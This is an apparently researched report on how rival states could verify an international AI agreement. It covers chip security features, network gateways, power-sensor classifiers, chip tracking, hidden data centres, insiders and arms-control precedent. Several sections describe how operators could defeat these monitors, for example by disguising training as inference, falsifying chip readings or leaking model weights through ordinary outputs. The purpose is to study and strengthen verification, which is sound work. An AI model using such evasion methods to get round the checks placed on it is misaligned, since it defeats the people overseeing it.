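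A fixed program can run only the checks its programmers thought of. Human auditors could follow up a strange result, but they would learn more about the model with each one they saw, and nobody can erase their memories. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do the auditing, since the inspectors and the company could wipe the agents' memory afterwards. They do not know when agents will be reliable enough.

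### Security features on the chip

Inspectors could get evidence about a data centre from the AI chips, from the cables between them or from instruments such as power meters. Baker and colleagues treat these as three separate layers, so that the scheme could still work if one failed. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence would provide three more layers.

The chips themselves are the best place to monitor what a data centre computes. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. This software could write a signed certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. It could also count its certificates, and because the operator could not lower the count, inspectors would notice if one were missing. The operator would keep the detailed records, and inspectors would test them only on protected computers.

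All of this depends on the chip's security, which has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had been officially certified to a high level. Baker and colleagues also cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies during 2024. Manufacturers often can't repair such faults after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

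A company that buys AI chips usually trusts the designer and the factory, but a Chinese inspector may trust neither Nvidia nor the American government, and an American inspector would feel the same about Huawei. The inspectors could take randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer and use an electron microscope to compare them with the design, but the designer would first have to disclose much of it.

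Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would use a second processor to check what an AI chip computes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that this "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor every instruction and all the data going in or out. It could add up the FLOP that a job used across many chips without counting any twice. Some versions would also block forbidden jobs. That would give great power to whoever controlled the permissions, so designers have suggested requiring several parties to agree before a job is blocked.

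A small processor with a published design is easier to secure than a whole AI chip, but anyone who breaks it defeats the entire system. The processor might also slow the AI chip down, since all the data must pass through the processor. Ansari found no published estimate of how large the slowdown would be.

A cheaper option is to use the counters already in H100s, which record FLOP, power consumption and other data. They are meant for finding faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's own software. They might be good enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative company, but a hostile government could falsify the readings.

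### Taps on the network

The chips in a large training job constantly exchange data, and a network tap can copy some of it from the cables. Analysts would compare the copies with the declaration to check whether the chips were doing anything undeclared. Inspectors could add taps to existing data centres and would not have to trust the AI chips.

The fastest connections carry about a terabyte per second. They are also proprietary and hard to reach, because manufacturers package some of them with the chips. Connections between servers are easier to tap but reveal less. Even these can carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps would have to record random samples or analyse the data immediately. If the data is encrypted, the operator would also have to supply the keys to a protected computer. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet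 solved the hardest problem, showing from the recorded data that the chips ran only the declared code.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid part of this problem by watching the boundary of the data centre instead. All traffic would pass through a "Secure Gateway Device", which would work as follows:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's address label that could carry a hidden message, and sends the packets out at regular times so that the timing can't carry one either.
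2. Where the new label needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. The device combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
3. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
4. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes. The operator must bring the matching data to a secure facility, where computers re-run the work.

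Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A splitter in the fibre-optic cable gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that they are getting only hashes. The splitter has no software to tamper with. Splitters elsewhere in the device let the inspectors monitor the operator's components in the same way.

So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre often carries 100 gigabits, some 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues note that existing network equipment does similar work at full speed. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

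The gateway would make it difficult to get a secret job's results out, but would not prevent the job from running. A short result would also be much harder to stop than a complete model. The largest weakness is that a model's ordinary answers could contain hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips all serving customers, about 40 megabits per second could escape, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results each time would reduce this leakage, because inspectors could then demand an exact match. The design also assumes that the building has no other connection to the outside world, which guards and physical inspections would have to ensure.

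### Power meters and other sensors

Sensors measure what a chip gives off or consumes, such as heat or electricity. Inspectors could use them to estimate how much computing a site has done, then subtract the work it declared. A secret job might make the declared work seem too slow, raise electricity use too high, or produce a pattern of power use that does not fit the declared work.

Small errors matter at this scale. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed performs about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. If the estimate is off by 3 per cent, the unexplained computing could be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a training run that Scher and colleagues want to ban. With 100,000 chips, an error of 0.3 per cent would hide the same amount. Sensors alone are therefore better suited to an agreement with high limits, or to one that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

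Operators have reason to fear that a sensor could be a spying device. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design, take random samples apart and keep the sensors off the internet. The most precise version would need a sensor for every AI chip, millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a chip's electricity use reveals what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a magnetic probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 AI chip and made 930 recordings of five seconds each. The chip ran 17 publicly available AI models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. A computer program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on AI models left out of its own training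 data.

Training stands out mainly because the chip must regularly update the weights. This step moves a lot of data but requires relatively little calculation, so power use briefly drops.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four different ways. They let the program learn from three of the disguises and then tested it on the fourth. It recognised at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only between 48 and 88 per cent under the most difficult one. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote it for that disguise, so it may not work against others. The disguises would hinder a cheat even if they escaped detection, because they slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

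An earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own readings instead of a probe. Its classifier was right about 98 per cent of the time across nine types of chip, but it caught only 43 per cent of training when the training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The operator's software supplies those readings and could falsify them. It can't alter the inspectors' own probe, but inspectors have to enter the building to attach the probe and prevent people from tampering with it.

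### Recognising permitted work

A program that looks for training must recognise it even when it is disguised in ways the program's designers did not foresee. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (preprint, November 2026), Kimpson instead trained a monitor to recognise only the declared work and raise an alarm at anything else.

He recorded 23.4 hours of electric current on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

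One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had its own monitor, and each monitor raised false alarms that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 an hour. They could choose to respond only when many monitors raised the alarm together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Kimpson did not test that approach.

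The monitor depends heavily on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left part of the declared work out of the recordings, the monitor often raised alarms almost constantly, so an inspector would soon notice the mistake. It was more dangerous if prohibited training got into the recordings, or if Kimpson set the alarm threshold using work the monitor had not learned, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

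Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, make them on several days and regularly test the monitor with training runs they arrange themselves. In a separate check, a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm means the work differed from what the operator declared, but the work may still be harmless. When the chip ran undeclared jobs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. A data centre with many customers would have to declare and record far more kinds of work than Kimpson did, or its inspectors would spend their time investigating ordinary business.

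The experiment was also much easier than a real inspection. The model had only 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. Kimpson did not adapt his disguises to defeat the monitor, whereas a government determined to cheat would study the monitor first. He also did not include the disguise that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

### What exists and what remains to be built

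Both H200 experiments used equipment from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It also says that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, with a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in presenting the field as promising, and its account gives no results from either project. Published results from the Lucid tests would be more useful than another successful test in which nobody tries to defeat the methods.

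| Method | In use or in a pilot | Laboratory results or simulations | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Commercial chips; the demonstration by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic | Researchers have repeatedly broken related security features | A version that could withstand a great power |
| Signed certificates from chips | A limited open-source version | None on AI chips under attack by a state | A complete record that the operator can't alter |
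| FlexHEGs | None | Ansari cites no working prototype | The guarantee processor and a measure of its effect on speed |
| Network taps | Amodo's pilot, under construction | Cankaya and colleagues' simulation | A working gateway, and a way to identify code from traffic between chips |
| Power sensors | Meters for whole buildings | Two studies, each on one H200 | Tests on many chips running frontier models |
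| Re-running | Amodo's pilot, under construction | Small experiments on training | A cluster that two rival states have secured together |

Ansari's broader review of 20 hardware methods also finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include chips that count their own FLOP and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such chips, and another four years to get enough of them into use.

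### Which agreements states could verify

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic and think states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their timetable is shorter partly because one of their schemes does not need new AI chips. It adds simple checking devices to existing data centres and sends hashes of the work to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The operator later brings its data there for testing, much as it would with Cankaya and colleagues' gateway.

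They deliberately assume that verification will be hard:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. Harack and colleagues then assess five families of agreement.

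| Family | Example | Could states verify it now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what they know about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
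| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The first three families resemble agreements that states have already made about other technologies. A state that joins a shared laboratory can see how its money is spent because it helps run the laboratory. Common safety standards and limits on training belong to the last family, which states mostly cannot verify today. Weapons are the hardest case, because they move around and no army wants a rival to examine them in detail.

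The conclusion that verification is feasible in data centres is a judgement about designs that nobody has yet tested against a state. Several researchers who support the field helped to write the report, and one of them, Miles Brundage, also co-wrote Baker and colleagues' paper. The two reports' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be. However, both identify specific missing devices that governments can fund and test before they sign a treaty.

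A few years may still be too long if an agreement is needed within Amodei's timetable, so the agreement might have to begin with weaker checks. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start at short notice because they need no new hardware.

States could also begin with a rule that is easier to check, such as Amodo's example of a promise to use certain chips only for inference, not training. Inspectors could test that with power sensors and a few re-runs, without reconstructing the history of every model. Such a rule would suit a temporary pause in training at a declared site, but it would not show whether the models running there were safe, or stop a company from using them to do AI research.

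## Finding hidden chips, data centres and projects

Even if inspectors knew what every declared data centre was doing, a rival might be training a forbidden model somewhere else. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten detection methods by whose cooperation they need. A state can use five of them without its rival's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three depend on the rival admitting inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports from chips, would require manufacturers to change their products.

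### How long a hidden stock would need

In arms control, "breakout time" is how long a state would need to get what an agreement forbids after deciding to break it. For a training limit, this is roughly the limit divided by the combined speed of the hidden chips. At half their peak speed, a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, as calculated earlier, and ten thousand would reach it in 2.3 days.

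*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that existing proposals would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The choice of limit greatly affects breakout time.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate power use | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
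| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months |

The same formula gives the number of chips inspectors can safely miss. If a government needs 90 days to notice a violation, verify the evidence and respond, its rival's hidden stock must stay below about 260 H100s under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but can be as large as 260,000 under a limit of 10²⁷.

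A real project would take longer than the table suggests, because engineers need to run experiments before the main training run. If the state still had to divert the chips and build a site, inspectors might also notice the project during the months that took. They would get no such warning if the state already had a secret data centre running when the agreement began.

### Following a chip from the factory

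Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on tracking chips rather than finding buildings. They think a state could easily hide a site with 5,000 AI chips, and that 20 such sites could train a model together over a network. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than one large site, a government could afford it. Chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

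The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Another plant then packages each processor with high-speed memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. After testing, the chips go into servers, which go to data centres.

Inspectors could take a count at each stage:

- At the factory, the floor area and the number of ASML machines put a ceiling on production.
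- At the packaging plant, deliveries of memory provide a second count, since each model of chip uses a known amount.
- In transit, every company that handles the chips signs for them.
- At the data centre, inspectors compare a random sample of chips with a registry of owners and locations. Cameras and guarded gates then show whether any chips leave.

A small sample is enough, as with re-running training. If 5 per cent of the chips on a site's list are missing, checking 60 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of revealing that at least one is missing.

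The inspectors then reconcile the totals. Suppose factories made a million H100s in a year. The registry lists 940,000 as installed and 45,000 as in storage or transit, and inspectors watched 10,000 faulty ones being destroyed. That accounts for 99.5 per cent of the chips, but the missing 5,000 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days, though they would need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁷.

If the chip records did not match, the parties could stop production until they did, which is feasible because there are so few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would have to be so large and complex. They therefore consider new chips a manageable problem. The millions of chips that companies bought before anyone kept a registry are a harder one.

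### What the totals show now

Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and say that analysts can trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of this remainder with further work, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

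A million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days. But a million is a rough upper limit on the number of chips at a hidden site, not an estimate. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that have never had to report them.

Public counts also contain mistakes. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from its count in April 2026, around 5 per cent of the world total, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. Inspectors with access to sales records should be able to count more accurately. They could start with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

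China's chips are harder to count because many arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The lower figure is close to what indictments and press investigations document, while the rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling.

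Other evidence confirms that the trade is large but does not narrow the range much. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records provide another check because both countries should report the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the difference were all H100 servers at 2025 prices, it would represent about 100,000 chips. But some of the servers may have had no AI chips, and countries sometimes record the origin of goods differently, so a gap like this is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

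Chips made in China never cross a border, so foreign customs data doesn't cover them. Epoch AI argues that export controls on chipmaking equipment have made it more expensive for China to produce AI chips on a massive scale, and that poor software makes Chinese chips harder to use. Both problems limit how much domestic production adds to the uncertainty, but foreign inspectors would still need access to Chinese factories to get an exact count. Chinese inspectors would want the same access to factories that supply American companies.

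Smuggling also complicates the first declaration, because a Chinese company that reported its smuggled chips would be admitting to a breach of American law and could expect sanctions. Unless the agreement protected companies that reported such chips, many would have reason to leave them undeclared even if they had no interest in a secret AI project.

Counting AI chips becomes harder the longer it is delayed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom alone shipped chips for Google with the computing power of two million H100s. If inspectors' margin of error stays at the same percentage, the number of chips they could miss grows with the total.

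### Checking a chip's location

A chip that could prove its location would save inspectors many visits. In the simplest method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location.

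The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. If a chip registered in Singapore never answers a server there in less than 30 milliseconds, inspectors should check whether it is there. The method reveals only a general area, which suits governments that don't want rivals to know the exact coordinates of their data centres.

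The secret key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could have another device reply in the chip's place. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be secure against the most capable states. A chip also has to be online to reply, so the agreement would need a rule for chips that stopped replying, such as requiring a prompt visit.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that location checks would take two to four years to develop. New chips would then need more than another year to make up most of the world's stock. Manufacturers could instead enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor. The cases might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, but the installers would first have to find the chips.

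Location checks could help one country enforce its export laws, but Wasil and colleagues think rival states would have to agree on common manufacturing standards to use them with each other. Governments usually check sensitive exports by visiting the buyer. Under the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, for example, officials check arms sales before and after shipment. Visits have not always worked for AI chips. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen cited a press investigation which found that smugglers with advance notice had deceived inspectors. A chip that signs a new number is harder to fake than a label on a server, so even a short-range version of the location check would make visits more reliable.

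### Looking for buildings

If states can track all new chips, they mainly need to search for hidden sites when the agreement begins. Satellites are the obvious tool, and cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre.

A site with 10,000 H100 chips produces about 10 megawatts of heat but may cover only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to have cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual for a building that small. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

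Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. This result fits what engineers know about cooling, but four sites are too few to establish the power level below which detection becomes impossible, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than independent researchers.

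Infrared cameras can detect heat from a building whose purpose is disguised, though Wasil and colleagues note that a state could put the site underground or release the heat into water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an undersea site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. The best time to find one would be during construction, because few factories and ships can do the work.

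Electricity records also help investigators find data centres, because a data centre uses almost the same amount of power day and night, while most offices and shops do not. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power continuously, so investigators would have to rule those out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is few enough to investigate one by one. At 0.1 megawatts, there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, among millions of other businesses that use as much power.

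Purchase records can point investigators to a hidden data centre before it uses any electricity. Banks already report suspicious payments to help catch money launderers, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Investigators could compare those reports with customs data to find chips that someone bought but that never reached a declared data centre.

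All these estimates become less reliable when a state is hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they do not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. A site with 10,000 would need six years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only 2.3 days to exceed the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues prefer. Searching for buildings can therefore provide reasonable confidence that a state is complying with a high limit, but very little that it is complying with a low one.

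### Surprise visits and military sites

A satellite image can show that a building has powerful cooling, but someone has to go inside to see whether it contains AI chips. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. Wasil and colleagues suggest such inspections for AI. The notice would have to be too short for the host to remove the chips first.

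A host state might refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors may presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation. An AI agreement could also make refusal itself a breach. That would stop a cheating state from simply refusing entry, but it would put an honest state in a difficult position if the building contained military secrets unrelated to AI.

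This will happen often if inspectors treat every large data centre as a suspect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centre electricity powers non-AI work, and some sites run classified government networks. They advise governments to build AI data centres away from military bases and other computing. Inspectors could then examine the AI chips closely without seeing much else.

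Many armed forces will still want AI chips on their bases. Inspectors could count the chips at the gate without going in, but they would not know what the chips were computing. An agreement would therefore have to cap the number of unexamined chips. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and 90 days needed to detect and respond, the total, on bases and elsewhere, would have to stay below the 260 calculated above. Few armed forces would accept such a small allowance. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, 260,000 chips could go unexamined, which might be enough for a compromise.

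### Learning from insiders

A secret AI project needs engineers, technicians, suppliers and guards, any of whom might report it, so the risk of exposure grows with the number of people who know. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 22 per cent with 50 people and 92 per cent with 500. If the government chooses more loyal staff, each with only a 0.05 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance with 500 people falls to 22 per cent.

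Money can increase those chances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and it awarded three whistleblowers $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch. But those people lived in a country where the law protected them. Someone who exposes a secret state project may face prison or worse, and threats against relatives may keep others quiet.

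A whistleblower programme would need a reporting channel that government surveillance can't detect and a promise of asylum abroad, ideally for close family too. Even so, the authorities might stop staff from contacting an inspector. The United States also imprisons people who disclose classified information, so both governments would have to change their laws to let people report violations to inspectors confidentially. These changes would help at declared sites, but a government that was deliberately cheating could ignore them.

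Regular private interviews with hundreds of researchers could let a whistleblower talk to inspectors without standing out. Scher and Thiergart want the interviews to take place on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. Inspectors could compare accounts for contradictions, but a government could coach its staff and later punish anyone it suspected of talking. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews would work because nobody knows how many accomplices could lie convincingly. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could also use them against their own citizens.

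A government would probably not offer its secret staff for interview, so inspectors should choose whom to interview. Scher and Thiergart think only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development or advanced chipmaking. Inspectors could compile a list from research papers, conference programmes and company records, then ask where those people now work. If dozens of chip designers had left their jobs and inspectors could not find them, that would be a strong reason to investigate further. Tracking people this way would also mean monitoring many who had done nothing wrong, and a government could use the same list to control its scientists.

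National intelligence agencies do not depend on a rival's laws or consent. They can recruit people inside a project, intercept communications and break into computers. They have long experience of spying on closed states, and according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few US–Soviet nuclear arms control treaties relied entirely on national technical means. However, recruiting agents is more dangerous where the authorities watch everyone closely. A state that finds evidence may be unable to publish it without exposing its source, and other countries may not believe an accusation they can't check.

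Agencies can also look for signs that a rival is using AI more capable than anything it has declared. A powerful model that ran factories or improved weapons might have visible effects, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could use such a model for AI research or cyber operations with much less chance of discovery.

No single method has to be very reliable if several are available. Suppose that counting chips, searching for sites and learning from insiders each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in time. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78 per cent. In the earlier game between two states, that is enough to deter cheating when racing alone is worth 5 or 9, but not when it is worth 21, which requires 85 per cent. The true chance would be lower than 78 per cent because the methods would not be fully independent. A government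 that can silence its scientists can probably also falsify its customs records.

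## What arms control shows about inspection and secrecy

Rival governments have argued over inspection since the first atomic bombs, and have refused it more often than they have accepted it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is complying may also give its rival useful information, such as where to strike or what to copy. They therefore expect agreements only where states can prove compliance without giving away such information, or where spies and satellites make inspection unnecessary.

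### When inspection reveals too much

In one model of arms control, one state could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming too. An agreement would spare both states from arming or fighting, but monitoring must catch cheating often enough that the first state prefers to comply. Monitoring must also not reveal so much that the second state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

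The first requirement can be written as a formula. Leaving out the small discount for waiting one period, the first state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the agreement saves, *G* is what a cheat gains from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

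Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch it at least 33 per cent of the time. If the chance is 20 per cent, the figure rises to 88 per cent. Suppose also that any inspection able to catch more than half of secret programmes would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. The states could then agree to ban the weapon with the 10 per cent chance, using monitoring that catches between 33 and 50 per cent of programmes, but not the one with the 20 per cent chance, because monitoring good enough to enforce that ban would reveal too much.

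In the model, if inspection revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither state militarily worse off than without an agreement, and both would save money. This is a strong argument for investing in ways to check AI without exposing secrets, though the model assumes that monitoring never produces a false accusation.

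One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons, but that office also guarded Saddam, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If the parties to an AI agreement treated every refused inspection as proof of cheating, they could make the same mistake.

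States also use secrecy to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in dockyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, where limits would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. A country short of AI chips might likewise prefer to keep its rival uncertain about its supply.

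The conflict between transparency and security is probably not the only reason agreements are rare. Vaynman has since given more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary, her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### What an AI inspector could learn

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between inspection and secrecy to be most severe when the item being inspected is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. A large data centre is neither small nor quick to build, so counting its chips should be fairly safe. The work those chips do is much harder to check safely, because inspectors would be examining the machines that hold the model weights, training data and algorithms.

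Stolen model weights are a more serious loss than most military secrets, because an inspector who copies the weights gives their government the model itself. An inspector who learns where a missile is can help target it, but their government does not gain the missile. Algorithms can leak without being copied, since an engineer may remember a useful idea after a brief look at the code.

A list of jobs run for an army could also reveal which weapons or operations it is preparing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided a similar problem by allowing close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that Iran could not safely have accepted more monitoring. An AI agreement could likewise cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones, but armed forces often rent computing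 from the same companies that serve the public.

A neutral inspectorate could help if it reported only whether a state was complying. Both states would have to believe that it was honest and that the other had not infiltrated it, and the Iraqi case makes that harder to assume.

### From the Baruch Plan to New START

The first plan for nuclear control was one of the most intrusive. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and send inspectors into any country to look for secret work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no state could veto punishment for violations.

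The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because inspectors would have entered a closed country and exposed its secret bomb project. It also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, since the plan would have kept the Soviet Union from getting a bomb while the United States still had several. Ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission supported the plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

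In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, but the Soviet Union refused. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that the Americans stood to gain an intelligence windfall from this "Open Skies" plan at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding weakness.

Satellites later provided much of the same information without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman argue that improvements in satellites explain why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks produced the SALT I agreements of 1972. Each side counted the other's missile silos from space without sending inspectors, so the missiles' designs stayed secret.

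The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles that satellites could easily miss because they moved around on trucks. The United States demanded inspections at any time and place until its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American weapons factories. The two sides settled for much less, with up to 30 inspectors from each country living outside one of the other's missile plants and checking what came out. A sensor at the Soviet plant could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one.

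The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases and counted the warheads on randomly chosen missiles. The hosts opened the nose of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The sealed computers proposed for AI would follow the same principle by showing inspectors only "pass" or "fail".

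Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the treaties with extensive inspections. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and the United States later withdrew from the treaty. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the case is better evidence about American intelligence than about inspections. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is often reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better monitoring alone would not have been enough to make it act.

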